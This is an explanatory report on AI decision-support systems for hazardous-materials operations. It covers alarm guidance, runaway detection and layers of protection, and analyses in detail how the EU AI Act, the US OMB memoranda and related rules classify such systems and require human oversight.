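# Decision-support systems for hazardous materials and the human-oversight requirement

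## What these systems do and how a hazardous plant is protected

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a diagnosis or a recommended action but leaves the decision to them. Companies that make, store or move hazardous materials (substances that can burn, explode or poison) use such software in their control rooms, and emergency crews use it at the scene of a spill. The operator is the person who acts on the advice, whether in a control room or at a spill. Laws on artificial intelligence, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight of the systems they class as high-risk. This means a person must be able to understand, question, override and stop the system while it is in use. How much safety that person adds depends on what the software does and on what other safeguards keep a fault from causing a release.

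### The kinds of system

When a chemical process goes wrong, the operator has to interpret the alarms, identify the likely cause, weigh the possible interventions and act before the process reaches a protective shutdown, according to *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for chemical plants. Vendors and researchers have built software to help with each step.

The first job of a decision-support system is to help operators handle alarms. Even the modest simulated formaldehyde plant used for the experiments in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) has 80 alarms, along with meaningless nuisance alarms. The simplest aid ranks alarms by urgency, while alarm guidance also suggests a response. Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, planned an alarm guidance tool with the oil company Chevron. According to Honeywell in Digital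 Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes*, the tool searches past records for the operator actions that brought the process back to normal after similar alarms.

The fullest public account of a real trial is Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). It reports results that Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, presented at a Honeywell user conference. The refinery has tested Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant on a delayed coker, a unit that breaks down heavy oil with heat. Alarm guidance covers more than 300 of the coker's tags (named points in the control system), and the refinery's own experts checked and approved it. The assistant was still under evaluation in mid-2026. Klein thought it most valuable for new operators, who are also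 the least able to notice when a past case does not fit the present one.

The same pilot included prediction. Klein reported that the software forecast dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and that operators had acted on at least two of its warnings. A second model, for drum levels, reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions the model does not cover. Honeywell (2025) claimed that the software forecast five events at Port Arthur, on average 12 minutes before the alarm, but Payne (2026), in *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*, reported that at the commercial launch the company put the average for its pilots at five to 10 minutes. Neither Honeywell's announcement nor Klein's account includes a count of false warnings or missed events, so the lead times are hard to evaluate.

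For reactors, the event to predict is a runaway. Some reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. If the heat builds up faster than the cooling system can remove it, the temperature climbs out of control. *RR530*, a summary from HSE, Britain's safety regulator, defines a runaway this way. A conventional detector raises an alarm when the temperature rises faster than a set rate. *Prevention, Detection and Mitigation of Runaway Reactions*, by Cusco, Zaldívar Comenges and colleagues, describes a subtler device, built by a European research project that ran from 2001 to 2005. The device needs only temperature readings. From the recent sequence of readings, it reconstructs the reactor's state as a point in an abstract space, follows a small volume V around that point, and computes the divergence, which is the rate of change of V divided by V. Small disturbances die away when the volume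 shrinks and feed on themselves when it grows, so the device gives a warning when the growth passes a threshold.

In a two-litre laboratory reactor, this gave a warning about 60 seconds earlier than the conventional check, and in tests with a 2,500-litre reactor, about 10 minutes earlier. Cusco and colleagues also ran the device on around 150 production batches at Rohm and Haas in Italy and 16 at Esteve Quimica in Spain without a false alarm. Those batches were normal operation, so they mostly show that the device avoids false alarms. The evidence that it detects runaways comes mainly from reactions that the researchers deliberately allowed to run away.

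*OperAItor* points out that a correct diagnosis or forecast does not tell an operator what to do. The system that Mietkiewicz and colleagues built addresses both diagnosis and response. It uses a probabilistic model that links causes, symptoms and possible actions to detect anomalies and recommend responses. In one scenario, the nitrogen supply that maintains the pressure in a tank fails. The operator has to switch to a backup supply and, because the backup starts slowly, also turn down a pump so that the pressure falls less quickly. An operator who only switches to the backup may still lose the tank pressure. Participants have used this system in a simulated control room, which differs greatly from a working plant.

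Emergency crews may not know what substance they are dealing with. CAMEO Chemicals, a free database from two American agencies, lets them search thousands of hazardous substances by name or identification number. According to NOAA's *About CAMEO Chemicals*, the database gives advice on firefighting, first aid and spills, and predicts the hazards that could arise if two chemicals mixed. According to EPA, a companion program called ALOHA estimates the zone that an airborne release would threaten.

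Language models could answer the same questions in ordinary language. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how well six models gave response advice on a sample of hazardous chemicals. A seventh model graded the answers against the official American guidebook, giving half marks for partly correct ones. The best of the six, GPT-4o, scored 52.7% on this test and 63.9% on a set of hazardous-materials quizzes. When the answer called for a number, such as an evacuation distance, the models often left it out or greatly overestimated it. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better, but a wrong distance in a fluent paragraph is harder to spot than a blank field in a database.

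### Three degrees of influence

Decision-support systems can present the same prediction in ways that leave operators with very different amounts to decide. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. For hazardous materials, a coarse three-level scale of automation is enough.

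At the lowest level, the software shows information. CAMEO Chemicals does this when it displays a datasheet. The Ovation Virtual Advisor, a control-room assistant that answers typed questions from manuals and system history, also mostly shows information. Its vendor, Emerson, claims in *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) that it does so without changing the control logic.

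At the next level, the software recommends an action, so the operator only has to judge a response rather than work one out. Judging a recommendation properly takes much of the same knowledge as producing it, but an operator can approve it without using that knowledge.

At the highest degree of automation, the software acts unless someone stops it. If a distracted operator does nothing, an automatic valve movement goes ahead, whereas a recommended one does not. The operator can still veto an action but no longer decides whether to start it, so the system is no longer decision support in the strict sense. Industry is moving in this direction. Honeywell is selling a platform called Experion Cognition, and its customer Borouge International, a petrochemical company, describes their joint project as the industry's first AI autonomous operations, according to SME Channels' *Honeywell unveils AI-powered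 Experion Cognition*. That description comes from a customer in a product launch, and the word "autonomous" does not specify what a person in the control room can still stop.

Research designs are harder to place on the scale because the check on a proposal need not be human. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes recovery actions, and an external validator, either a set of formal rules or a simulation of the plant, tests each proposal before it is carried out. *OperAItor* considers a second language model as the judge. A person could review proposals after such a validator, or there could be no human review.

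The degrees are also hard to separate in practice. A display that shows one probable cause, with the matching procedure already open beside it, comes close to a recommendation, however it is labelled in the manual.

### From a fault to a release

Plants that handle dangerous substances use several protections in sequence, so that no single failure leads to a release. Engineers call these layers of protection. In the version reproduced in Purdue University's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511*, the international standard IEC 61511 arranges them roughly as follows.

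After the process design has removed what hazards it can, the first layer of protection is normal control. Automatic loops hold temperatures, pressures and flows at their set values, and higher-level software tunes the plant for profit. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) points out that this higher-level software respects the plant's constraints only while its model of the process remains valid. An abnormal situation takes the plant outside the range where that model is valid, and the remaining automatic responses are to sound alarms and, as a last resort, shut the process down.

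The alarm is the second step. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes its purpose as notifying the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response. An alarm cannot correct the problem by itself, so engineers usually count the alarm and the operator's response together as one layer of protection.

The operator is therefore the third step, but only under certain conditions. Purdue University lists what analysts need before they may count on a human response: an actual alarm rather than just a reading on a screen, a continuously staffed post, procedures and training for that alarm, and about 20 minutes before the hazardous condition results. It also warns against counting the operator's response more than once.

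The next protection is the automatic trip, a separate system that shuts the process down without a human decision. Engineers call it a safety instrumented system. It should have its own sensors, logic and valves. A trip interrupts production, so operators always have a reason to try to solve the problem before one happens.

Pressure relief is the last protection before a vessel fails. A valve or bursting disc opens when the pressure gets too high and lets the contents escape to somewhere less dangerous. This works only if the designers foresaw the reaction they would have to relieve. In November 2024, a runaway reaction in a 2,500-gallon reactor at Givaudan's caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, produced pressure faster than the relief system could release it. The vessel burst and two workers died, according to Processing Magazine's report on the official investigation, *Chemical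 Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion*.

Engineers rate each layer of protection by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. A layer rated 0.1 fails one time in ten. If the layers are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a few mediocre layers can together provide very good protection. Layers that rely on the same component are not independent. Suppose a tank's control loop and high-level alarm both read the same level gauge. If the gauge sticks and the loop overfills the tank, the alarm will not sound, so multiplying by the alarm's rating would understate the risk.

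### The reactor adviser

The following example and its numbers are invented, but the failure probabilities are of a size that engineers commonly use. A batch reactor runs a heat-producing reaction while one ingredient flows in gradually, and a cooling system removes the heat. A decision-support system, the reactor adviser, reads the process sensors and recommends one of three actions: "continue", "stop the feed" or "quench". After the feed stops, the ingredient already in the vessel keeps reacting. Quenching floods the vessel with a cold liquid that halts the reaction and ruins the batch.

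| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Cooling failures | one in ten years |
| Time from the first alarm until the reaction can no longer be stopped | 12 minutes |
| Probability of failure on demand, unaided operator | 0.1 |
| Probability of failure on demand, automatic trip | 0.01 |
| Probability of failure on demand, relief system | 0.01 |

With no operator, the trip would have to handle a cooling failure once a decade. An unaided operator who fails one time in ten reduces that to about once a century. Even this tenfold reduction is a generous estimate, because 12 minutes is well short of Purdue's 20.

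Real reactors can run away as quickly. In December 2007, a runaway reaction destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Jacksonville, Florida, while it was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. The CSB, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, traced the runaway to a probable cooling failure (CSB, 2009). About 10 minutes passed between the first report of a cooling problem and the explosion, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

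An operator who has the final say may still miss bad advice if the check relies on the same faulty data as the adviser. Suppose a reactor's temperature sensor has drifted and reads low when the cooling fails. An alarm sounds for low coolant flow, but the adviser receives a normal temperature and recommends "continue". The operator checks the temperature display, which also shows a normal value because it uses the same sensor, so the check can't reveal the error. An independent reading would help, meaning a measurement that doesn't come from the sensors or software on which the advice depends, such as a pressure gauge on its own line.

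Even with that gauge on the wall, the operator needs a reason and the time to look at it. Every minute spent on verification comes out of the twelve available. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a guide to rating human responses as layers of protection, observes that other tasks are almost always under way when an operator has to respond. People also tend to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information, which is known as automation bias. An operator who would have reacted to the coolant alarm alone may not act on it when a usually reliable system recommends carrying on.

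The value of 0.1 therefore applies to the operator only when the adviser is switched off. Advice could lower or raise the value, depending on its quality. Approving the recommendation is not an additional layer of protection beyond the alarm response, because the same person does both at the same desk within the same 12 minutes.

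## How to decide whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a decision-support system is high-risk only if it qualifies by one of two routes in Article 6. The first covers AI that forms part of a product, such as a pressure vessel, that EU safety law already regulates. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, such as keeping a gas network safe. The Act has no category for hazardous materials, so software that advises on a chlorine tank is not high-risk just because chlorine is poisonous. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements, including human oversight, while most other decision-support software does not have to meet any of them.

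The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended part of the Act's high-risk test in July 2026, partly because the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for companies to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the most detailed official interpretation, predates the amendment by two months and sorts dozens of examples into high-risk and not high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Authorities will probably still use them as a benchmark, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The draft quotes the pre-July definition, so the regulation prevails wherever the two differ.

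### The test as a sequence of questions

The provider decides whether a system is high-risk. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Authorities can overrule the provider's decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The provider can work through the following questions.

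1. Does the software count as AI? It must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations.
2. What is the software for, judging by its instructions, sales material and technical documents together?
3. Is it a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product?
4. Does that law require an outside body to assess the product? If the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both yes, the system is high-risk.
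5. If not, does the purpose match a use listed in Annex III? If it does not, the system is not high-risk.
6. If it does match, does an exception in Article 6(3) apply? If none does, the system is high-risk.

The first question is whether the system counts as AI under the Act, and most decision-support systems will. A fixed alarm limit or a datasheet lookup probably involves no inference in the Act's sense, but a model that forecasts a temperature or recommends an action does involve inference, even if it doesn't use machine learning. The European Union lists expert systems and other knowledge-based software among the types of AI that inspection bodies may have to assess.

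The second question gives providers some control over the result, though less than it seems. The European Commission looks at how the provider presents the product as a whole. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't change the classification if the brochure promotes those uses.

A provider also cannot avoid the listed-use route by leaving the decision to a person. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a listed use remains listed. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status.

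### Products under EU safety law

Two of the laws in Annex I matter most on a hazardous site. Directive 2014/68/EU covers pressure equipment, including many reactors, boilers and pressurised tanks. Directive 2014/34/EU, known as ATEX, covers equipment for places where gas, vapour or dust could explode. ATEX also applies to safety and control devices outside the danger zone if they help protect against explosions, so a system in a control room can still be covered.

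The European Commission includes software supplied separately from the equipment, such as updates, add-ons and remote services, provided it is meant to be part of the regulated product. In process plants, a vendor often connects advisory software to the control system of a whole unit. The alarm guidance in the Port Arthur trial, for instance, covers more than 300 tags. It is unclear whether such software is a component of any particular pressure vessel or just something the company runs alongside its vessels, and none of the draft's examples answers this.

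Software that is part of a regulated product must then qualify as a safety component, but software that is itself a regulated product skips this step. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever the provider built it to do. The July amendment spelled out the first test and left the second unchanged.

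Two of the European Commission's examples for the purpose test are close to the reactor adviser. One is AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures such as a shutdown. The other monitors gas concentrations in an explosive atmosphere and commands a shutdown. Unlike the reactor adviser, both systems act on the plant themselves. However, the Commission's list of safety functions also includes monitoring and detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, without requiring the software to respond to them.

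The Commission's main example of the failure test is a household gas appliance. AI that tunes the burner for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it still qualifies if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Failure includes missed events, false alarms, gradual drift and late output. The danger has to be more than theoretical. The Commission counts it as endangerment if the AI keeps a product in an unsafe state or prevents a protective response, and a wrong recommendation to "continue" could do either.

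The European Union also added two paragraphs to Article 6. The first, Article 6(1a), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The second, Article 6(1b), overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An advisory system that helps an operator through a cooling failure does not qualify for the user-assistance exclusion, because that assistance concerns safety.

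Providers may have a better argument based on the wording of Article 6(1b), which requires that the failure "would" endanger people, whereas the Commission's draft says "could". A provider might argue that wrong advice only "could" cause harm, because the operator would also have to accept it and the automatic trip would have to fail. No court has yet ruled on that argument. If it succeeded, it would exempt almost any component in a plant with several layers of protection, which is a good reason to doubt it.

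#### Which equipment needs outside assessment

The law must also require third-party conformity assessment for the product. This usually means that a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, checks the design, the production or both. Whether pressure equipment and ATEX equipment need this assessment depends on their category.

| Equipment | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
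| Pressure equipment, category I | The manufacturer alone |
| Pressure equipment, categories II to IV | A notified body takes part |
| ATEX category 1 (explosive atmosphere present continuously, often or for long periods) | A notified body takes part |
| ATEX category 2 (explosive atmosphere likely to occur), electrical equipment and combustion engines | A notified body takes part |
| ATEX category 2, other equipment | The manufacturer, which lodges its file with a notified body |
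| ATEX category 3 (explosive atmosphere unlikely, and brief if it occurs) | The manufacturer alone |

The table gives the ATEX categories for surface industry; mines have separate ones. The pressure directive applies only above 0.5 bar over atmospheric pressure, and the category rises with pressure, volume and the danger of the contents. A production-size reactor that holds flammable vapour at a few bar is normally well above category I. An open mixing tank is not covered, even if its contents are toxic enough to poison everyone on shift.

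Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows official technical standards throughout. According to the European Commission, doing so does not lower the risk class, because the law still subjects the product to stricter scrutiny than ordinary self-assessment. Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count if a law requires it only for reasons such as radio interference, so a wireless transmitter does not by itself make a monitoring system high-risk.

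#### Machinery

Chemical sites also use machinery, such as centrifuges, compressors and robots that handle drums. Until July 2026, machinery law was in Section A of Annex I, alongside the pressure and ATEX directives, so high-risk AI in machinery had to meet the AI Act's own requirements. The European Union has moved machinery law to Section B. AI in machinery can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, no longer apply to it directly.

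Those requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. Under the amendment, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation, which is separate from Annex III of the AI Act. The additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, keep a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. A company that buys an AI-equipped centrifuge should therefore look for the oversight rules in machinery law, although the Commission has yet to write the details.

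Pressure equipment and ATEX equipment remain in Section A, so the AI Act applies to them directly. The Commission can still limit particular requirements, including human oversight, if the product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and a use not listed there does not qualify under the annex, however dangerous it is. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include chemical manufacturing, so an ordinary chemical plant falls outside it. Chemical-accident law, mainly the Seveso III Directive, still governs the plant but does not affect this classification.

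Some hazardous sites fall within the listed industries. The European Commission counts natural gas production, treatment and storage, as well as liquefied natural gas terminals, as gas supply. It excludes oil production, refining and pipelines. A coker like the one in Port Arthur would therefore fall outside point 2 if it were in Rotterdam, while a gas treatment plant next door could be covered. Hydrogen production is not part of the electricity entry or on the list for gas. Point 2 also leaves out safety components for nuclear energy production. It covers waterworks, some of which store chlorine.

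According to the European Commission, the company using the system must be in the right industry and must also be a critical entity, meaning one that a member state has identified as critical under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The provider may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because companies are not required to disclose it. The Commission says such a customer can demand compliance in its purchase contract without giving the reason.

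This condition is open to challenge. According to the draft, the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the resilience directive. That definition covers infrastructure that is necessary for an essential service, and the Commission itself added the requirement that a government has formally identified the company. Point 2 also places "critical" before "digital infrastructure" but not before gas or water supply. A court could find that a small gas network with no formal designation still falls within point 2, since a leak there can kill people as easily as a leak in a designated network.

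Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sets priorities for dispatching them. This includes a system that assigns the only hazardous-materials crew to one of several chemical spills, whether or not the system is a safety component. A tool that identifies the substance or calculates an evacuation distance after the crew arrives seems to fall outside point 5(d), because it neither dispatches anyone nor ranks calls. However, a wrong evacuation distance could do as much harm as a late crew.

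A company could also make a decision-support system high-risk without intending to. Annex III lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a system meant to help run the plant may become a high-risk employment system if the company uses the system's records to score its operators.

#### The exceptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that matches a listed use but does not materially influence decisions. The exceptions do not apply to the product route. The European Commission interprets all four narrowly:

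- A system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents or spotting duplicates. Scoring or ranking information goes too far, so software that ranks alarms by urgency would not qualify.
- A system may improve the result of work that a person has already finished, provided it does not replace the result with a materially different one.
- A system may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, for a person to review properly. Software that checks last month's shift decisions for inconsistencies might qualify.
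- A system may do preparatory work, such as indexing or searching. A tool that finds the right page of the emergency manual might qualify, but one that recommends an action for the event in progress does not.

Most decision-support systems fail on that last distinction because their purpose is to judge the case at hand. A provider cannot avoid this by splitting an adviser into separate modules for search, ranking and recommendation. The Commission assesses linked modules as one system if their joint output influences the decision, and it explicitly applies this to systems of cooperating AI agents. A system that profiles individuals can never use the exceptions. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database.

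McCann FitzGerald expects the exceptions to matter little for critical infrastructure. A system used in a gas network is a safety component only if it directly protects the network, which is more than a clerical task.

### The dispute over advisory systems

The hardest question is whether a system that only advises can be a safety component. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe the distinction between assistance functions and safety-critical control as a borderline case. Two examples from electricity grids show how small the difference is.

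In one example, an AI system detects anomalies, predicts outages and warns the grid's control centre, where an operator can take precautions such as switching loads. The European Commission does not consider this system high-risk, because it is one precaution among several, does not act by itself and "only enriches" the operator's options. In the other example, an AI system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, including shutdown procedures. The Commission considers this system high-risk, although a person makes the decision here too.

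The draft guidelines are the more reliable source for these labels. The European Commission also reproduces the examples on its AI Act service-desk website, but it lists the high-risk and non-high-risk ones together under a single heading about high-risk uses. Anyone who reads only that page will mistakenly think the outage-warning tool is high-risk.

#### The case for a narrow reading

On the narrow reading, decision-support software is not a safety component of infrastructure. The European Commission requires a safety component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and excludes systems that are merely supportive or informational. The software's advice protects the infrastructure only if someone acts on it. The Commission also tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and if the software fails silently, the alarms, the operator and the automatic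 trip are still in place.

Almost everything on a control-room screen relates to safety in some way. If every trend display and manual search counted as a safety component, companies would face the full cost of compliance for modest tools, and some would not install useful early warnings. The European Union raises a similar concern in the recitals of the July amendment, where it explains that the old definition risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the risks justified.

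#### The case for a broad reading

The broad reading is based on the failure test, which is largely missing from the narrow reading. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies as a safety component if its failure endangers people, whether or not it acts directly. Article 6(1b) now repeats this rule and does not limit it to regulated products. The Commission's infrastructure chapter was written before the amendment and includes only components that perform a safety function, so it may not match the law it interprets.

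The European Commission's reasoning about the outage-warning example is also incomplete. It observes that a false warning does not create an outage, but leaves out the more dangerous error, in which the software reports nothing and the operator, trusting it, does nothing. In its chapter on regulated products, the Commission counts missed events as failures.

Other examples in the draft fit badly with a rule that providing information does not count. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, although it only measures. A tool that translates between drivers and a traffic control centre is also high-risk. So is a system that spots overweight objects on weak bridges, even though the Commission calls it an additional safety component that is not needed to manage the bridge. Patrol robots in a heating plant are not high-risk because they can only detect problems, even though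 detection is on the Commission's own list of safety functions.

The purpose of the law is a further argument against excluding software from the high-risk class because a person decides whether to act on its advice. Human oversight is most useful in such systems, and the exclusion would remove the requirement for it.

#### Which reading fits a hazardous plant

The two grid examples are easier to reconcile if the relevant harm is physical. An outage mainly interrupts a service, while a wrong shutdown decision can destroy equipment and injure people. The Commission does not state this distinction in the examples, and the distinction does not explain every label, since the high-risk system also supports ordinary load distribution. But it is the best available explanation, and it suggests that the outage-warning tool is a poor precedent for a reactor or a gas main, where the event to avoid is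 an explosion.

The broad reading is therefore stronger for software that recommends what to do in a dangerous event. The narrow reading still works for tools whose errors the people and equipment handling the emergency would catch or be unaffected by. A provider can test this by assuming the software wrongly reports that the process is safe. If operators who believed the report would leave the process in a dangerous state, the provider should treat the software as a safety component. This settles only one question in the sequence, because the software must still belong to a regulated product or a listed industry.

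### Four cases

The table shows how the test applies to two versions of the reactor adviser and two other systems. The classifications are judgements, since no court or authority has ruled on cases like these.

| System | Route | Likely class | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor adviser sold with a pressure vessel | Product | High-risk if the vessel is in category II or above | 2 August 2028 |
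| The same software sold as an efficiency tool | Product | High-risk if it is part of the same vessel; otherwise probably not | 2 August 2028 |
| Leak adviser for a gas network | Listed use | Probably high-risk if the network company is a critical entity | 2 December 2027 |
| General chatbot asked about chemicals | Neither | Not high-risk | No date |

Suppose the manufacturer of the reactor vessel supplies the reactor adviser with the vessel and advertises the adviser as a way to prevent runaway reactions. That purpose alone makes the adviser a safety component. The manufacturer might object that the system in the Commission's pressure example triggers a shutdown, while the adviser only recommends one.

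Under the failure test, a decision-support system can endanger people even if an automatic trip backs up the operator. With an unaided operator, the trip has to act about once a century. If wrong advice stopped the operator from ever responding, the trip would have to act once a decade. It might still work every time, but the danger would be ten times greater, and the European Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard.

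Suppose the vendor sells the same software to raise yield and save energy, and never mentions safety. The purpose test no longer covers it, and the vendor will cite the exclusion for performance optimisation in Article 6(1a). But the software still recommends when to quench, which ruins the batch and so does nothing for yield, and an error would be as dangerous as before. If the software remains part of the vessel, Article 6(1b) should make it high-risk, like the efficiency control in the gas appliance.

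The result changes if the vendor removes the emergency advice. If a version that only suggests feed rates, within limits the control system enforces independently, were to fail, it would waste money but not endanger anyone.

The classification may also change if the vendor sells the same software separately. An adviser that is not part of a regulated product cannot qualify as high-risk through the product route, and Annex III does not list chemical plants. The software would then not be high-risk, even if the vendor advertised it for preventing explosions. This is an odd outcome for a law that classifies by risk, and it makes the unresolved status of plant-wide software one of the most important questions for the chemical industry.

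The company that uses the software, which the Act calls the deployer, can also change whether the system is high-risk. The European Commission says that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. This could happen to a chemical company that bought an efficiency tool for its certified reactor and then wrote it into the procedure for runaway reactions.

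The leak adviser analyses flows and pressures in a gas network to locate suspected leaks, and recommends which section to isolate. Gas supply is a listed industry, and a missed leak lets gas collect where it can explode. The exception for preparatory work does not apply, because the adviser's recommendations concern a specific event. The network company's best counterargument is that the adviser resembles a pipeline tool that the European Commission places outside the high-risk class because it predicts maintenance needs while separate safety systems keep working. The comparison is weak unless automatic valves would isolate the leak anyway, because the adviser deals with an emergency already in progress. If no member state has identified the company as critical, the draft puts the adviser outside the class whatever it does.

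If the leak adviser is part of certified gas-detection equipment for explosive atmospheres, it may also qualify as high-risk through the product route. The provider then follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

A general chatbot is the easiest of the four to classify because answering questions about chemicals is not a listed use and the chatbot is not a component of any equipment. It may give the worst advice, as the test by Surana and colleagues suggests, but error rates do not affect the classification.

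If a provider presents a system as suitable for practically everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission considers those uses part of the system's purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. A chatbot marketed for any task in any control room, including those for gas networks, could therefore become high-risk.

### Dates, existing systems and the final guidelines

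The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the listed-use route and from 2 August 2028 for systems on the product route. The European Union postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready.

Systems already on the market or in service when the relevant date arrives are exempt until their design changes significantly. A reactor adviser installed in July 2028 could run for years without meeting the oversight requirement, while an identical one first put on the market that September would have to meet it from the first day. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. For software whose vendor regularly retrains or replaces the underlying model, whether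 those updates count as significant changes could become the main point of dispute. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include a fire service's dispatch software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The draft guidelines give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, but the amended Article 111 has replaced that date. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, and Jones Day expected the final version before the first obligations apply in December 2027. A provider should check whether the Commission has adopted the final version before relying on any of the draft's examples, particularly the two from the electricity grid.

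## Other rules that apply: United States, South Korea and chemical-accident law

Outside the EU AI Act, chemical-accident rules matter most to a chemical company installing advisory software. They apply whether or not the software counts as AI, and they require the company to assess a change to its process, update its procedures and train its operators before putting the change into effect. The AI-specific rules in the United States and South Korea cover far fewer sites. The US rules bind federal agencies, and the South Korean rules list nuclear facilities but not chemical plants.

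### The American memorandum on federal agencies' AI

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It covers AI that agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. It does not cover private chemical plants, but it may cover a contractor that runs a government-owned plant, because the contractor uses the software on an agency's behalf.

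The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety, critical infrastructure and public safety. Agencies must also presume that AI is high-impact if it is used for certain listed purposes, which include the "transport, safety, design, development, or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents". The EU AI Act lists no equivalent purpose.

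The presumption applies only where the AI is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. It would probably not cover a search tool that a chemist consults alongside several references, but it would cover an advisory system whose recommendations operators normally follow. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the system does not meet the definition, and the agency must normally publish a summary of that decision.

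According to OMB, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so leaving the decision to a person does not take a system out of the class. The European Commission takes the same view of listed uses. OMB's definition requires the system's advice to be "a" principal basis for a decision, and a decision can have more than one. The advice can therefore meet the definition even if operators compare it with independent readings. An agency arguing that this comparison makes the advice only one consideration among several would also need evidence that operators do it, since a written instruction proves little.

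OMB's requirements would also not cover a reactor adviser built entirely from hand-written rules, because OMB excludes software whose behaviour depends only on human-defined rules. The EU AI Act, however, can cover expert systems.

#### What changed from 2024

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024). In the earlier memorandum, the corresponding class was "safety-impacting" AI, and the entry on chemicals was "controlling the transport, safety, design, or development of hazardous chemicals or biological agents". The 2025 wording drops "controlling" and adds "use", so it more clearly covers advice on the everyday handling of a substance.

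The new presumption is narrower in another respect. The old one applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity, which could include giving advice that an operator weighs against other information. Such advice might not be a principal basis for the decision, so it is unclear which memorandum covers more decision-support systems. The 2024 list also named nuclear reactors, materials and waste, which now have to fit under broader entries such as the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure.

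Both memoranda set minimum practices for AI in these classes. The table compares the ones that matter most for a hazardous process.

| Practice | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Conditions as close as possible to real use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, with plans to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Required, with an independent evaluation | Required, with an independent review and a signature from the person accepting the risk |
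| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review at least once a year | Continuous, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Training | Periodic, specific to the system, and covering problems such as automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system |
| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions that the AI may not make without additional oversight | The agency ensures oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for the use |
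| Fail-safe | Required if immediate human intervention is not practicable | Required when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |

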